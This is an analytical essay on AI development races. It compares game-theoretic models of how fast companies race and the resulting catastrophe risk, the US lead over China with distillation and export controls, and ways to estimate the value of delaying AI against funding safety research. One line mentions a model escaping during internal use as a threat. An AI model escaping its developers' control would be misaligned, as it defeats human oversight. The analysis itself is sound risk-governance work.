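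| Who sets the pace | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, if speed did not affect who won the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
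| Four companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The 69 months is not a realistic forecast, because the companies would do almost no capability research for nearly six years while their compute grew about 2,900-fold, and it is hard to see who would pay for that. The common rule is also the best one for the companies rather than for society, since it leaves out customers and everyone else a catastrophe would harm.

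The version with at most 12 months of delay is more realistic, but it leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. The minimum compute shares discussed earlier, which also increase safety research, lower the risk to 16 percent with the same delay.

### When only one company slows

The next table shows what happens in Gan's scenario when one company commits to a lower share for capability research and the other two respond.

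| Share used by the company that slows | Share its rivals then choose | Chance of catastrophe if only one slows | Chance if all three use the lower share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even a company that almost stops reduces the chance of catastrophe by only about a quarter as much as a common rule would. Most of that reduction comes from removing its own contribution to the danger. If its rivals continued at 50 percent, the chance would fall from 75 to 61 percent. It falls to 57 percent when the rivals also slow down a little, which they do because they have less to gain from hurrying when one competitor is nearly out of the race. But if the prize were smaller compared with the rest of the business, they would respond to a competitor's slight slowdown by speeding up.

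Gan's formulas imply that a company that slows down by using only 10 percent of its compute for capability research would finish about ten months after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to about a fifth. If it used only 0.06 percent, it would finish four years after them and have about a 1 percent chance of winning.

A short pause may also set a company back further as AI takes over research. 80,000 Hours gives the example of OpenAI pausing for a month while Anthropic has AI that can do all of its research. Anthropic could make several months' worth of progress at today's pace in that month, so OpenAI would fall further behind than it would by pausing now. A company that plans to slow down only when the danger is greatest may therefore be unable to do so without being overtaken.

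Gan finds one way to remove the reason for racing without limiting research directly. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its research added. The companies would then choose the same slow pace as they would under a common rule. But a company that published a month late would have a month's head start, and foreign rivals could use the findings too.

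### How far to trust the racing numbers

Gan assumed that racing companies put half of their compute into capability research, then set κ to the value that made this their best choice, rather than estimating it from how AI markets behave. The scenario therefore shows how strong competition would have to be for companies to race at that speed, and what would follow if they did. It can't show that competition causes them to race that fast.

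Sometimes no value of κ works. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, the same total danger is packed into less time, so each extra month with a dangerous model adds more risk. This cancels much of the benefit of learning more, and a company whose rivals put 50 percent of their compute into capability research would do better either to slow almost to zero or to go as fast as possible. Companies still race in these cases. If Gan keeps κ at 0.075, companies facing a takeoff period of 9 or 12 months put 95 percent of their compute into capability research.

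The calculation also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent. Delay then reduces the risk so little that companies would put more than half of their compute into capability research even if speed had no effect on who won the prize. The median estimates in the surveys of AI researchers mentioned earlier were 5 to 10 percent. Company leaders who agree with those estimates would race even without a valuable prize.

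At a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the calculation works. The common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, so the gap between racing and coordination is 21 percentage points instead of 69.

The value of arriving first is uncertain too. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that the most popular model among users of Cursor, a coding tool, changed nearly every month in 2025. If customers switch this easily, a head start may be worth less than Gan assumes. If κ were half as large, racing companies would take 29.4 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent. But programmers' choices in 2025 are weak evidence about a race in which the leader's AI may be building its own successors.

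### Could companies restrain one another?

In Gan's model, companies choose one research share for the whole takeoff period, so they can't punish a rival for speeding up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate, and there is no danger until either company's capability gets ahead of it. After that, both companies risk losing everything.

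For example, suppose a racing company gains one unit of capability a month, while safety knowledge grows by half a unit. Each unit raises a company's own profits by 4 percent and lowers its rival's by 2 percent. Profits then grow by 2 percent a month if both companies race and by 1 percent if both keep to the pace of safety research. Racing therefore adds 1 percentage point to monthly growth, so the companies cannot sustain a slower pace if the hazard is below 1 percent a month.

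Now suppose that one company is slightly ahead and its rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the pace of safety research, it gives up half of its own 4 percent growth but avoids the danger until the rival catches up. This is worthwhile if the hazard is above 2 percent a month, so at that level constant racing cannot last. Between 1 and 2 percent, the companies may either race or restrain each other, depending on what each expects the other to do. In symbols, with a constant hazard, this middle range is

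(1 − g)(α − β) ≤ hazard ≤ (1 − g)α,

where g is the speed of safety research relative to racing, α is the growth in profits from a company's own progress and β is the loss from its rival's. Profits from frontier AI may respond much more strongly than in the example, which would raise both thresholds.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier in this model, because companies give up less growth by going only as fast as the research allows. In Gan's scenario, companies that are already racing speed up instead, because they have less to gain from delay when AI is safer. This loses some of the research's benefit. Safety research might therefore either help companies slow down together or encourage them to go faster.

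Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company that can hide its progress for longer can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, the companies can restrain each other only if each discovers the other's progress soon enough. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, find that knowing more about one another could make competitors take greater risks. But in their model, competitors choose their safety level only once, so they cannot use the information to enforce a bargain.

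Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They agree with Gan that more companies make the race more dangerous. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds* reports the more hopeful result that if a company can convincingly commit to going slowly, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's main case, by contrast, rivals hardly react to a small slowdown.

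They also find that limiting compute can backfire when there are few companies, because a company with more resources can devote more to safety. So a compute limit might also need to come with a minimum share for safety research. The theory about the number of companies is less settled than it looks. Polborn (2025) earlier found that two competitors are enough to create the danger and that additional competitors make everyone less reckless, which is a reason to be careful about merging AI companies for the sake of safety.

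The models disagree most about whether a large enough danger would stop the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it can, because the danger depends only on the most capable company, which can remove it for a while by slowing down. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, companies may race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that competitors race however large the catastrophe would be.

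A company with a clear lead can prevent a catastrophe for a while by slowing down. If a company has two equally capable rivals, slowing down would mostly just change who causes the catastrophe, so it would do better to campaign for a rule that binds all three. Critics suspect that such rules would mainly protect the largest companies' profits, but companies that want to be more careful also have good reason to support them.

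### What the White House Accord leaves out

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is not binding. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no penalties, does not require companies to publish the audit results, and does not limit the speed of development or the compute used for capability research. It suggests that governments might later write the four steps into law, but those steps would still not limit how fast each company could develop AI.

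Audits could still reduce the risk if they led companies to do more safety research. Gan tests this by having all three companies give safety research 25 percent of their compute instead of 5. The companies respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 53.6 percent. If the companies also follow a common rule on capability research, the chance falls to 4.1 percent.

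The scenario probably exaggerates how much the companies would speed up. Using 25 percent of their compute for safety and 75 percent for capability leaves none for customers. The model leaves out the lost revenue because it counts only the companies' final payoff, but real companies need that revenue. If they kept capability research at 50 percent, the risk would be about 46 percent by Gan's formulas, which is lower than 53.6 percent but still far above what they could achieve by also slowing down together.

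So far, AI companies have supported voluntary restraint more than they have practised it. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI all supported pacing soon after Amodei's September essay. But the pauses of 2026 were partial and did not oblige rivals to stop. This is roughly what the racing models predict, since a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still lose by slowing down first.

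### How far ahead is the United States?

A rule that binds every American company would not bind Chinese ones. People often describe the race between the two countries as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that people overestimate the benefits of racing, that haste makes a catastrophe more likely, and that a country that races gives its opponents more reason to race too. If an American slowdown made a Chinese one more likely, the United States could not treat China's speed as fixed when choosing its own.

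A country with a lead can also slow down for a while even if its rival does not. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead in capability at 4 to 8 months. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk puts it at 6 to 7 months, based partly on Epoch AI's comparison of publicly released models. The analyst suspects the true lead is about two months longer, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

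These figures do not show how long the United States could pause, because Chinese companies make some of their progress by following American ones and would have less to follow if the Americans stopped. The best-known method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. Chinese companies can also copy efficient methods, buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old, or steal secrets.

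According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for AI as China. ChinaTalk cites an Institute for Progress estimate that such an advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, of which China recovers about 6.5 through distillation. Without American work to follow, China would therefore be 13 to 14 months behind. This fits the AI Futures Project's estimate, mentioned earlier, that a rival would take about a year to catch up. Combined with the project's estimate of the lead, that implies Chinese companies would advance at about half their present pace if the United States halted. But China would catch up by the end of that year, so a government that wanted to stay ahead would have to restart sooner.

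### Would slowing down use up the lead?

Limiting the compute that American companies use for AI research would shorten their lead, but less than proportionally. A 16-to-1 compute advantage is four doublings, so if it produces a 13-month lead, each doubling is worth about 3.3 months. Halving American research compute would then reduce the lead to just under 10 months, before accounting for copying. If Chinese companies still recovered half of that by copying, the actual lead would fall from 6.5 months to about 5.

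A stricter limit would be riskier. The AI Futures Project's minimum shares amount to a fivefold cut in compute for capability research. By the same rough calculation, that cut would eventually shrink the actual lead to less than 3 months if Chinese companies kept using their compute as they do now. The AI Futures Project would let American companies speed up again if China were about to overtake them. Doing so would require good information about Chinese progress and leave little time to react.

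If American companies continued their research but held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to learn from older models, and the real American lead might stay the same or even grow. ChinaTalk's analyst points out that this isn't pacing, because capabilities would advance as fast as before. The delay would give people time to test a model before its release, but would not protect them from a model that escaped while its developer was using it internally.

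Release delays could also make restraint between American companies harder. Each company would have more time to build a hidden lead, and hidden leads make restraint fail in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Evaluators with access to internal models could reduce this problem.

Evidence on how much China gains from copying is scarce, and published estimates vary a good deal. The gain is also changing. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data available for distillation by 90 to 99 percent, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. The defences hide a model's reasoning, but developers who use it for programming can still see the code it writes and many of its actions. ChinaTalk's analyst thinks Chinese companies have copied most in programming, which is also the area that matters most for automating AI research.

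If the defences work, the American lead should grow, but China's progress will depend less on America's. An American slowdown would then no longer slow China much, so each month of it would use up closer to a full month of the lead.

The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to stop foreign governments from stealing their models, so a company that raced to build a very powerful one might soon lose it to China. If companies slowed down and used the time to improve their security, the United States might have a larger lead when it mattered most.

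### Can export controls lengthen the lead?

American export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips, but Chinese companies have got round them by renting chips in other countries. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, certain overseas data centres need a licence to supply these companies with large amounts of computing power. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some existing suppliers must get permission by 17 February 2027 to keep supplying them.

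Some Chinese companies could face long delays. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months and thinks the interval could grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model in November, but that could slip into 2027. Both accounts come from unnamed people familiar with the companies, who attribute part of Zhipu's possible delay to American defences against distillation rather than to the new rule.

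The effect on China as a whole may be smaller. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. If each doubling of the American compute advantage is worth 3.3 months, ending remote access would add a little over a month to the lead before copying. Ending smuggling as well would bring the gain to nearly three months. The controls would extend the lead further if they also slowed the growth of Chinese compute for several years.

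The largest Chinese companies have other ways to cope. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have stockpiled Nvidia chips, and middlemen may be able to rent computing power in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan. Smaller companies are more vulnerable, because they make no profit and need new models to attract investment. Huawei's chips could eventually fill the gap, but China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

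Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that chip controls and defences against distillation could together widen the gap to as much as nine months. This projection came within weeks of the new rule, so there has been little time to see whether the controls work.

A longer lead over China would not make American companies slow down. All three companies in Gan's scenario are American, and they race through the takeoff period in 18 months without any Chinese competition. They would need a domestic rule that applied to all of them before they could use the lead for safety research.

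## How should estimates of tractability treat a deadline that can move?

Donors and people choosing careers usually decide between delaying AI and speeding up safety research before anyone knows which laws or agreements will pass. They often compare options by estimating tractability, meaning how much of a problem extra resources would solve. The usual method of estimating tractability treats the deadline as fixed, so it works better for research than for delay.

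### How much does a doubling solve?

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets out the standard method. The organisation gives career advice, and it wanted to know how much good one more person or dollar would do in different fields. It breaks this into three quantities that are easier to estimate:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase per extra dollar).

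The three factors in the 80,000 Hours framework are scale, solvability and neglectedness. Solvability, its term for tractability, is the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling the direct effort would be expected to solve. If doubling the effort would solve 5 percent of each of two problems, but one receives $10 million a year and the other $100 million, solving that 5 percent costs ten times as much for the second problem.

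80,000 Hours used to score solvability qualitatively. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains the switch to doublings and suggests that a doubling might remove 10 to 100 percent of the damage from an easy problem but only about 1 percent from a hard one. Each quantity now gets a score on a scale where two extra points mean a tenfold increase. A doubling that would solve the whole problem scores 8 for solvability, and one that would solve a tenth of it scores 6.

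*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that if we think in doublings of spending, and a problem's importance and tractability stay the same however much people spend, progress must grow with the logarithm of total spending. Each doubling then achieves as much as the one before, although it costs twice as much.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a reason to expect this in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He considered problems that people solve completely once they have done enough work, and not at all before that, such as proving a conjecture. If nobody knows the required amount even to the nearest factor of ten, a reasonable guess spreads the probability evenly over a logarithmic scale. The chance of success after z units of work is then

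log(z/x) / log(y/x),

where x and y are the smallest and largest amounts that might be enough. Every doubling of z between x and y adds the same chance of success. The approximation fails if people know more about the problem, for example that it includes a long, repetitive task of predictable size.

For a problem with a deadline, z is the rate of work multiplied by the time available, so a delay increases z just as hiring does. This is compatible with 80,000 Hours' definition, since campaigning for delay can count as direct effort. But its neglectedness score uses annual spending or current staff, and the organisation says it has no general way to account for future effort. Someone who estimates solvability by asking what twice as many researchers would achieve by 2030 is treating the deadline as fixed, so their estimate will leave out the value of work that moves it.

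### Models in which spending cannot move the date

More detailed models include time explicitly but still treat the date as something people can only forecast. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked whether safety researchers should prepare for AI of roughly human level arriving soon, within 20 years, or later, 20 to 70 years away. In his model, an extra unit of work aimed at one of these cases has a value proportional to

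p × n / r,

where p is the probability of that case, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work people will have done on it by the deadline. Dividing by r reflects logarithmic returns, because one more unit matters less when there are already many.

He collected estimates from a few researchers at his institute. Their median estimates were that an early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as a later one, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, and that the later case would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying the three gives 3.3, so work on the early case was about three times as valuable as work on the later one, even though the early case was less likely. The individual estimates varied so much that combining the lowest ones gives a ratio of about 0.12, and combining the highest gives about 150.

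Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes that work on a problem attracts more work, so the total grows exponentially. Raising the total by 1 percent today therefore keeps it 1 percent higher until the deadline. With logarithmic returns, that adds the same chance of success no matter when the deadline comes. In this model, work on the later case was about 1.5 times as valuable. He designed the two models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay between them.

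Neither model lets spending change p, but we can calculate what would happen if it did. With Cotton-Barratt's medians, the probability of the early case is about 18 percent. If each doubling of work adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, ten times as much work adds 33 points. Moving one percentage point of probability from the early case to the later one would therefore raise the overall chance of success by 0.33 points. Achieving the same gain through research would take about 14 percent more total work on the early case.

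Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, came closer to including delay. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI of roughly human generality.) They modelled a funder who spends some money on research and some on influence over AI development, including through policy, and saves the rest. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve as preparedness grows. The model averages this chance over the dates when AGI might arrive. In most cases, the best strategy in the model was to spend 5 to 35 percent of the money each year, split about equally between research and influence.

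In this model, influence makes a good outcome more likely but can't delay AGI. Cook and Corlouer list this as a limitation and suggest, as a more difficult extension, letting the forecast of arrival dates depend on the amount of influence. They expected this change to make little difference if AGI was close, because funders could do little to delay it, but were less sure about longer timelines.

Another result suggests how valuable extra time near the end could be. In some versions of the model, the funder learns from a "fire alarm" exactly when AGI will arrive. A six-month warning, during which the funder spends 10 percent of its money, raises the chance of success by 36 percent compared with no warning. A one-year warning with 20 percent of the money raises it by 56 percent. The warning doesn't delay AGI, so these figures show the value of being able to spend at the right time. All the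 results depend on about 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each of his estimates, "sometimes no more".

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, also fixes the date. People spend a share s of GDP on safety each year for T years, and then face a single risk of extinction. In the main version, T is ten years, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk. The fraction removed is therefore

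1 − 0.5^(s × T).

Spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years removes 6.7 percent of the avoidable risk. Spending 2 percent for ten years or 1 percent for twenty removes 12.9 percent. Jones tries values of T, the number of years of spending, from 5 to 20, but the people in the model cannot choose T. If they could, adding a year to a ten-year period would reduce the risk by as much as raising the annual budget by a tenth.

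This also means that if safety spending is useless in Jones's model, delay is useless too. Gilson (2026) reports that the best level of spending was zero in about a third of Jones's 10 million simulations, because either the risk was negligible or the spending was ineffective.

### A model with two levers

A small model can compare research and delay on the same scale. Its inputs are invented, so its results illustrate the arithmetic but do not estimate the real chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

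Researchers produce 1 unit of safety knowledge a month, and the deadline is 36 months away. The amount they need is somewhere between about 1 unit and 1,152. That range covers ten doublings, and the required amount is equally likely to fall in any of them. The expected 36 units lie exactly in the middle, so the chance of success is

50% + 10 percentage points × log₂(units/36).

Cotton-Barratt suggested using the logarithmic approximation when no tenfold range seems more than about 30 percent likely to contain the answer. Here the figure is 33 percent, so the uncertainty is about as great as he had in mind.

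If funders double research spending for the whole 36 months and returns follow the square-root rule, researchers produce 41 percent more, or 50.9 units. That is half a doubling, so it adds 5 points. A 12-month delay without extra money gives 48 units and adds 4.2 points. The delay that matches a doubling of research spending is

36 × (√2 − 1) = 14.9 months.

With only 18 months left it would be 7.5 months, because each extra month is then a larger fraction of the total.

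The answer depends heavily on how much faster research goes when spending doubles. The next table compares four assumptions about this speedup. The one from Gan covers only compute.

| Assumption | Speed of research after doubling spending | Matching delay with 36 months left | Matching delay with 18 months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diminishing returns, as in Jones's model | 2 times | 36 months | 18 months |
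| Square-root rule | 1.41 times | 14.9 months | 7.5 months |
| Cook and Corlouer's estimate | 1.23 times | 8.3 months | 4.2 months |
| Gan's assumption about compute | 1.21 times | 7.5 months | 3.7 months |

Under Cook and Corlouer's range of uncertainty, the matching delay with 36 months left would be between 2.6 and 18.6 months. Measuring returns to research better would therefore improve estimates for both routes.

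Other uncertainties matter less for the comparison. If people could rule out the three lowest doublings, each of the remaining seven would be worth 14 points instead of 10, and the benefits of delay and extra funding would rise in proportion. If researchers already had 36 units at the start, doubling their funding would add only 2.7 points and a 12-month delay only 2.2. In both cases, doubling research funding would still match a delay of 14.9 months, because the two produce the same amount of knowledge.

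Growth in safety research makes a bigger difference. If the rate of work doubles every year, the knowledge produced after t months is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. Doubling research spending still adds 5 points, but a 5.4-month delay is now enough to match that, and a 12-month delay adds 11 points, because the extra months come at the end, when research is fastest.

But a delay could stop this growth if safety research is speeding up mainly because AI systems are improving. If the rate of work then stayed at its month-36 level, the matching delay would be 6.3 months. This is still much shorter than 14.9 months, so a growing field gives delay an advantage even if the growth stops when the delay begins.

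### What does each route cost?

Two kinds of work can achieve equal results but differ in value for money. The delay that a career has to produce depends on the number of researchers, but for a funder it also depends on how much money each kind of work already receives. Suppose research has a budget of $100 million over the 36 months and delay work has $10 million. Doubling research costs $100 million and adds 5 points. Doubling delay work costs $10 million, so it gives the same return per dollar if it adds half a point, which takes a delay of 1.3 months.

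80,000 Hours' scores give the same answer. Doubling research solves 5 of the remaining 50 points, or a tenth of the problem, which scores 6 for solvability. Work on delay that solves a hundredth of the problem scores 4 for solvability, but it scores two points higher for neglectedness because its budget is smaller, so the totals are equal.

This comparison slightly overstates the case for delay. The first $10 million of extra research money does more good than the average over a doubling, because returns diminish. It would add 0.69 points, so delay work would have to gain 1.8 months to match it. The same funders may also have to pay the researchers during the extra months, in which case delay work would have to gain 3.3 months.

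On the other hand, doubling *direct* effort may fall far short of doubling total effort. If philanthropists pay for a quarter of safety research and AI companies pay for the rest, doubling the philanthropists' part raises the total by only 25 percent. Under the square-root rule, this adds 1.6 points, the same as a delay of 4.2 months. 80,000 Hours counts only direct effort when it scores neglectedness, and accounts for everything that others are doing in the solvability score. Someone who based solvability on a doubling of all research but neglectedness on the philanthropists' budget would greatly overestimate what each extra dollar for research achieves.

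The scores are also very coarse. 80,000 Hours considers the choice between two problems a close call if their scores differ by 3 points or less, and 3 points is a factor of about 32. With the invented budgets, the choice between research and delay would be a close call if doubling delay work gained anywhere from about a day to six years.

We lack a figure for how much time delay work would gain. Cotton-Barratt's follow-up essay, *Areas of endeavour*, extends his argument from single problems to whole fields, and its examples include lobbying for a range of related policy changes. If delay work follows the pattern he describes, each doubling of its budget should gain about as much as the last. Cook and Corlouer are less optimistic. They guess that half of a funder's influence over AI development fades within about 2.8 years, and that competition could eventually make influence 50 times as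 expensive as it was in 2015. If they are right, a low price for delay work today is weak evidence that it will still be cheap in a few years.

### Small chances of long delays

Campaigns for delay seldom gain a predictable number of months. A campaign for a treaty, for example, will probably fail but might gain many years. A natural way to value such a campaign is to multiply the length of the delay by the chance of getting it. By that method, a 1 percent chance of a ten-year delay is worth as much as a certain delay of 1.2 months.

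In the two-lever model, with a constant rate of research, a 1 percent chance of a ten-year delay is worth less than half as much as a certain delay of 1.2 months, though the expected delay is the same. The 1 percent chance adds 0.21 percentage points to the chance of success, while the certain delay adds 0.47. This is because many months of a long delay do less good than the first few. The first month raises the stock of knowledge from 36 units to 37 and adds 0.39 points, while the last month of a ten-year delay raises it from 155 to 156 and adds only 0.09.

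80,000 Hours scores a 10 percent chance of solving a whole problem the same as certainly solving 10 percent of it. That rule gives the right answer here if the estimator works out how much of the problem each possible delay would solve and then averages those amounts. Averaging the lengths of the delays first gives the wrong answer.

An extra $10 million of delay work would be as good per dollar as doubling research if it added half a point. The table shows what the work would have to achieve to add that much.

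| Length of the delay if the campaign succeeds | Points added if it succeeds | Increase needed in the chance of success | Expected delay at that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.8 | 64 percentage points | 1.3 months |
| 10 months | 3.5 | 14 percentage points | 1.4 months |
| 5 years | 14.2 | 3.5 percentage points | 2.1 months |
| 10 years | 21.2 | 2.4 percentage points | 2.8 months |

A campaign for a ten-year delay needs more than twice the expected delay of a campaign for a two-month delay, but it may still be the better choice. Raising the chance of a ten-year treaty by 2.4 percentage points could be easier than raising the chance of a two-month waiting period by 64 points, particularly if the waiting period already has a good chance of passing.

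Faster growth in research removes most of the penalty. If the rate of safety work doubles every year, a 1 percent chance of a five-year delay adds 0.50 points, compared with 0.57 for a guaranteed delay of 0.6 months. Growth offsets diminishing returns because researchers produce much more knowledge in the later months. Lengthening the delay to ten years would add nothing, since researchers would have reached the top of the range, 1,152 units, in less than five years.

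A small chance of a long delay can be better than a certain short delay if the problem is known to be hard. Suppose safety were known to require between 72 and 144 units. A certain delay of 1.2 months would take researchers from 36 units to 37.2, which is still too few to help. A ten-year delay would take them to 156 and guarantee success, so a 1 percent chance of it would add one percentage point to the probability of success. People who share Soares's view that alignment requires decades of theory done in order have this kind of reason to prefer ambitious campaigns. Cook and Corlouer's S-shaped curve has a similar effect, because extra preparedness achieves little until the world gets near the steep part.

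Research can also have a low chance of success. A 1 percent chance of a breakthrough that makes researchers ten times as productive for all 36 months adds 0.33 points. A certain 9 percent improvement in productivity has the same average effect on output but adds 1.24 points. Discounting ambitious campaigns for delay without doing the same for ambitious research programmes would be unfair.

### Side effects and double counting

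The two-lever model leaves out the side effects of both routes. If doubling research spending also advanced capability enough to bring the deadline forward by 3 months, it would add 3.7 points instead of 5, and a delay of 10.7 months would add as much. The doubling would have to bring the deadline forward by 10.5 months to lose its whole benefit, which is far more than the average spillover assumed in Gan's scenario.

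A catastrophe may happen during a delay. If nothing else goes wrong, a 12-month delay raises the chance of success from 50 to 54.2 percent, but a 7.7 percent chance of some other catastrophe during the extra year would cancel that gain. For someone who thought the chance of success was only 10 percent, the same delay would raise it to 14.2 percent, and would be worthwhile unless the extra year carried a risk above 29 percent. Pessimists about safety research therefore have less to lose by waiting, as long as they think the research is making some progress.

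Gan's "value of a month" is the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay, so it includes this side effect. It plays roughly the same role for delay as tractability does for research, except that it can be negative.

Each route can also increase the amount of research the other adds. Twelve extra months produce 12 units of research at the ordinary rate, but 17 if funders have doubled the research budget. In the two-lever model, however, the delay raises the chance of success by 4.2 percentage points in both cases, because the 17 units add to a larger stock of research and logarithmic returns exactly cancel the advantage.

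That cancellation results from the assumed range. If the required amount were equally likely to be any figure from 0 to 120 units, doubling research spending would add 12.4 points and a 12-month delay would add 10. Doing both would add 26.6, about 4 more than the sum. In that case, estimating the two routes separately and adding the results would underestimate the benefit of combining them.

Adding separate estimates can also count the same benefit twice, because moving compute from capability research to safety also delays the deadline. Suppose that with 18 months left, a company raises safety's share of its compute from 5 to 15 percent by cutting capability research's share from 50 to 40 percent. Under Gan's assumptions, safety research goes 37 percent faster and the deadline comes 1.3 months later. In the two-lever model, the faster research adds 4.5 points and the delay adds 1, for a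 total of 5.5. An analyst who credits all 5.5 points to safety compute and then counts the delay again under pacing gets 6.5.

If the company took the compute from customers instead, the deadline would not move, and reallocating the compute would add only 4.5 points. The tractability of a given increase in the safety budget therefore depends on who gives up the compute.

How an analyst defines the problem can also distort the estimate. 80,000 Hours warns that a narrowly defined problem tends to look more pressing than a broad one. An analyst who separates delay from the rest of AI safety will count little spending on it and score it as highly neglected. That is reasonable if the estimate of solvability also covers only what that spending pays for. But a dangerous-capability test may both help researchers improve a model and persuade a regulator to hold it back. If the research budget pays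 for the test, crediting the resulting delay to the campaigners' $10 million would make their work look better than it is. The analyst could avoid this by making a single estimate of the test's effect on the chance of success, through both knowledge and delay, and dividing it by everything spent to get it.
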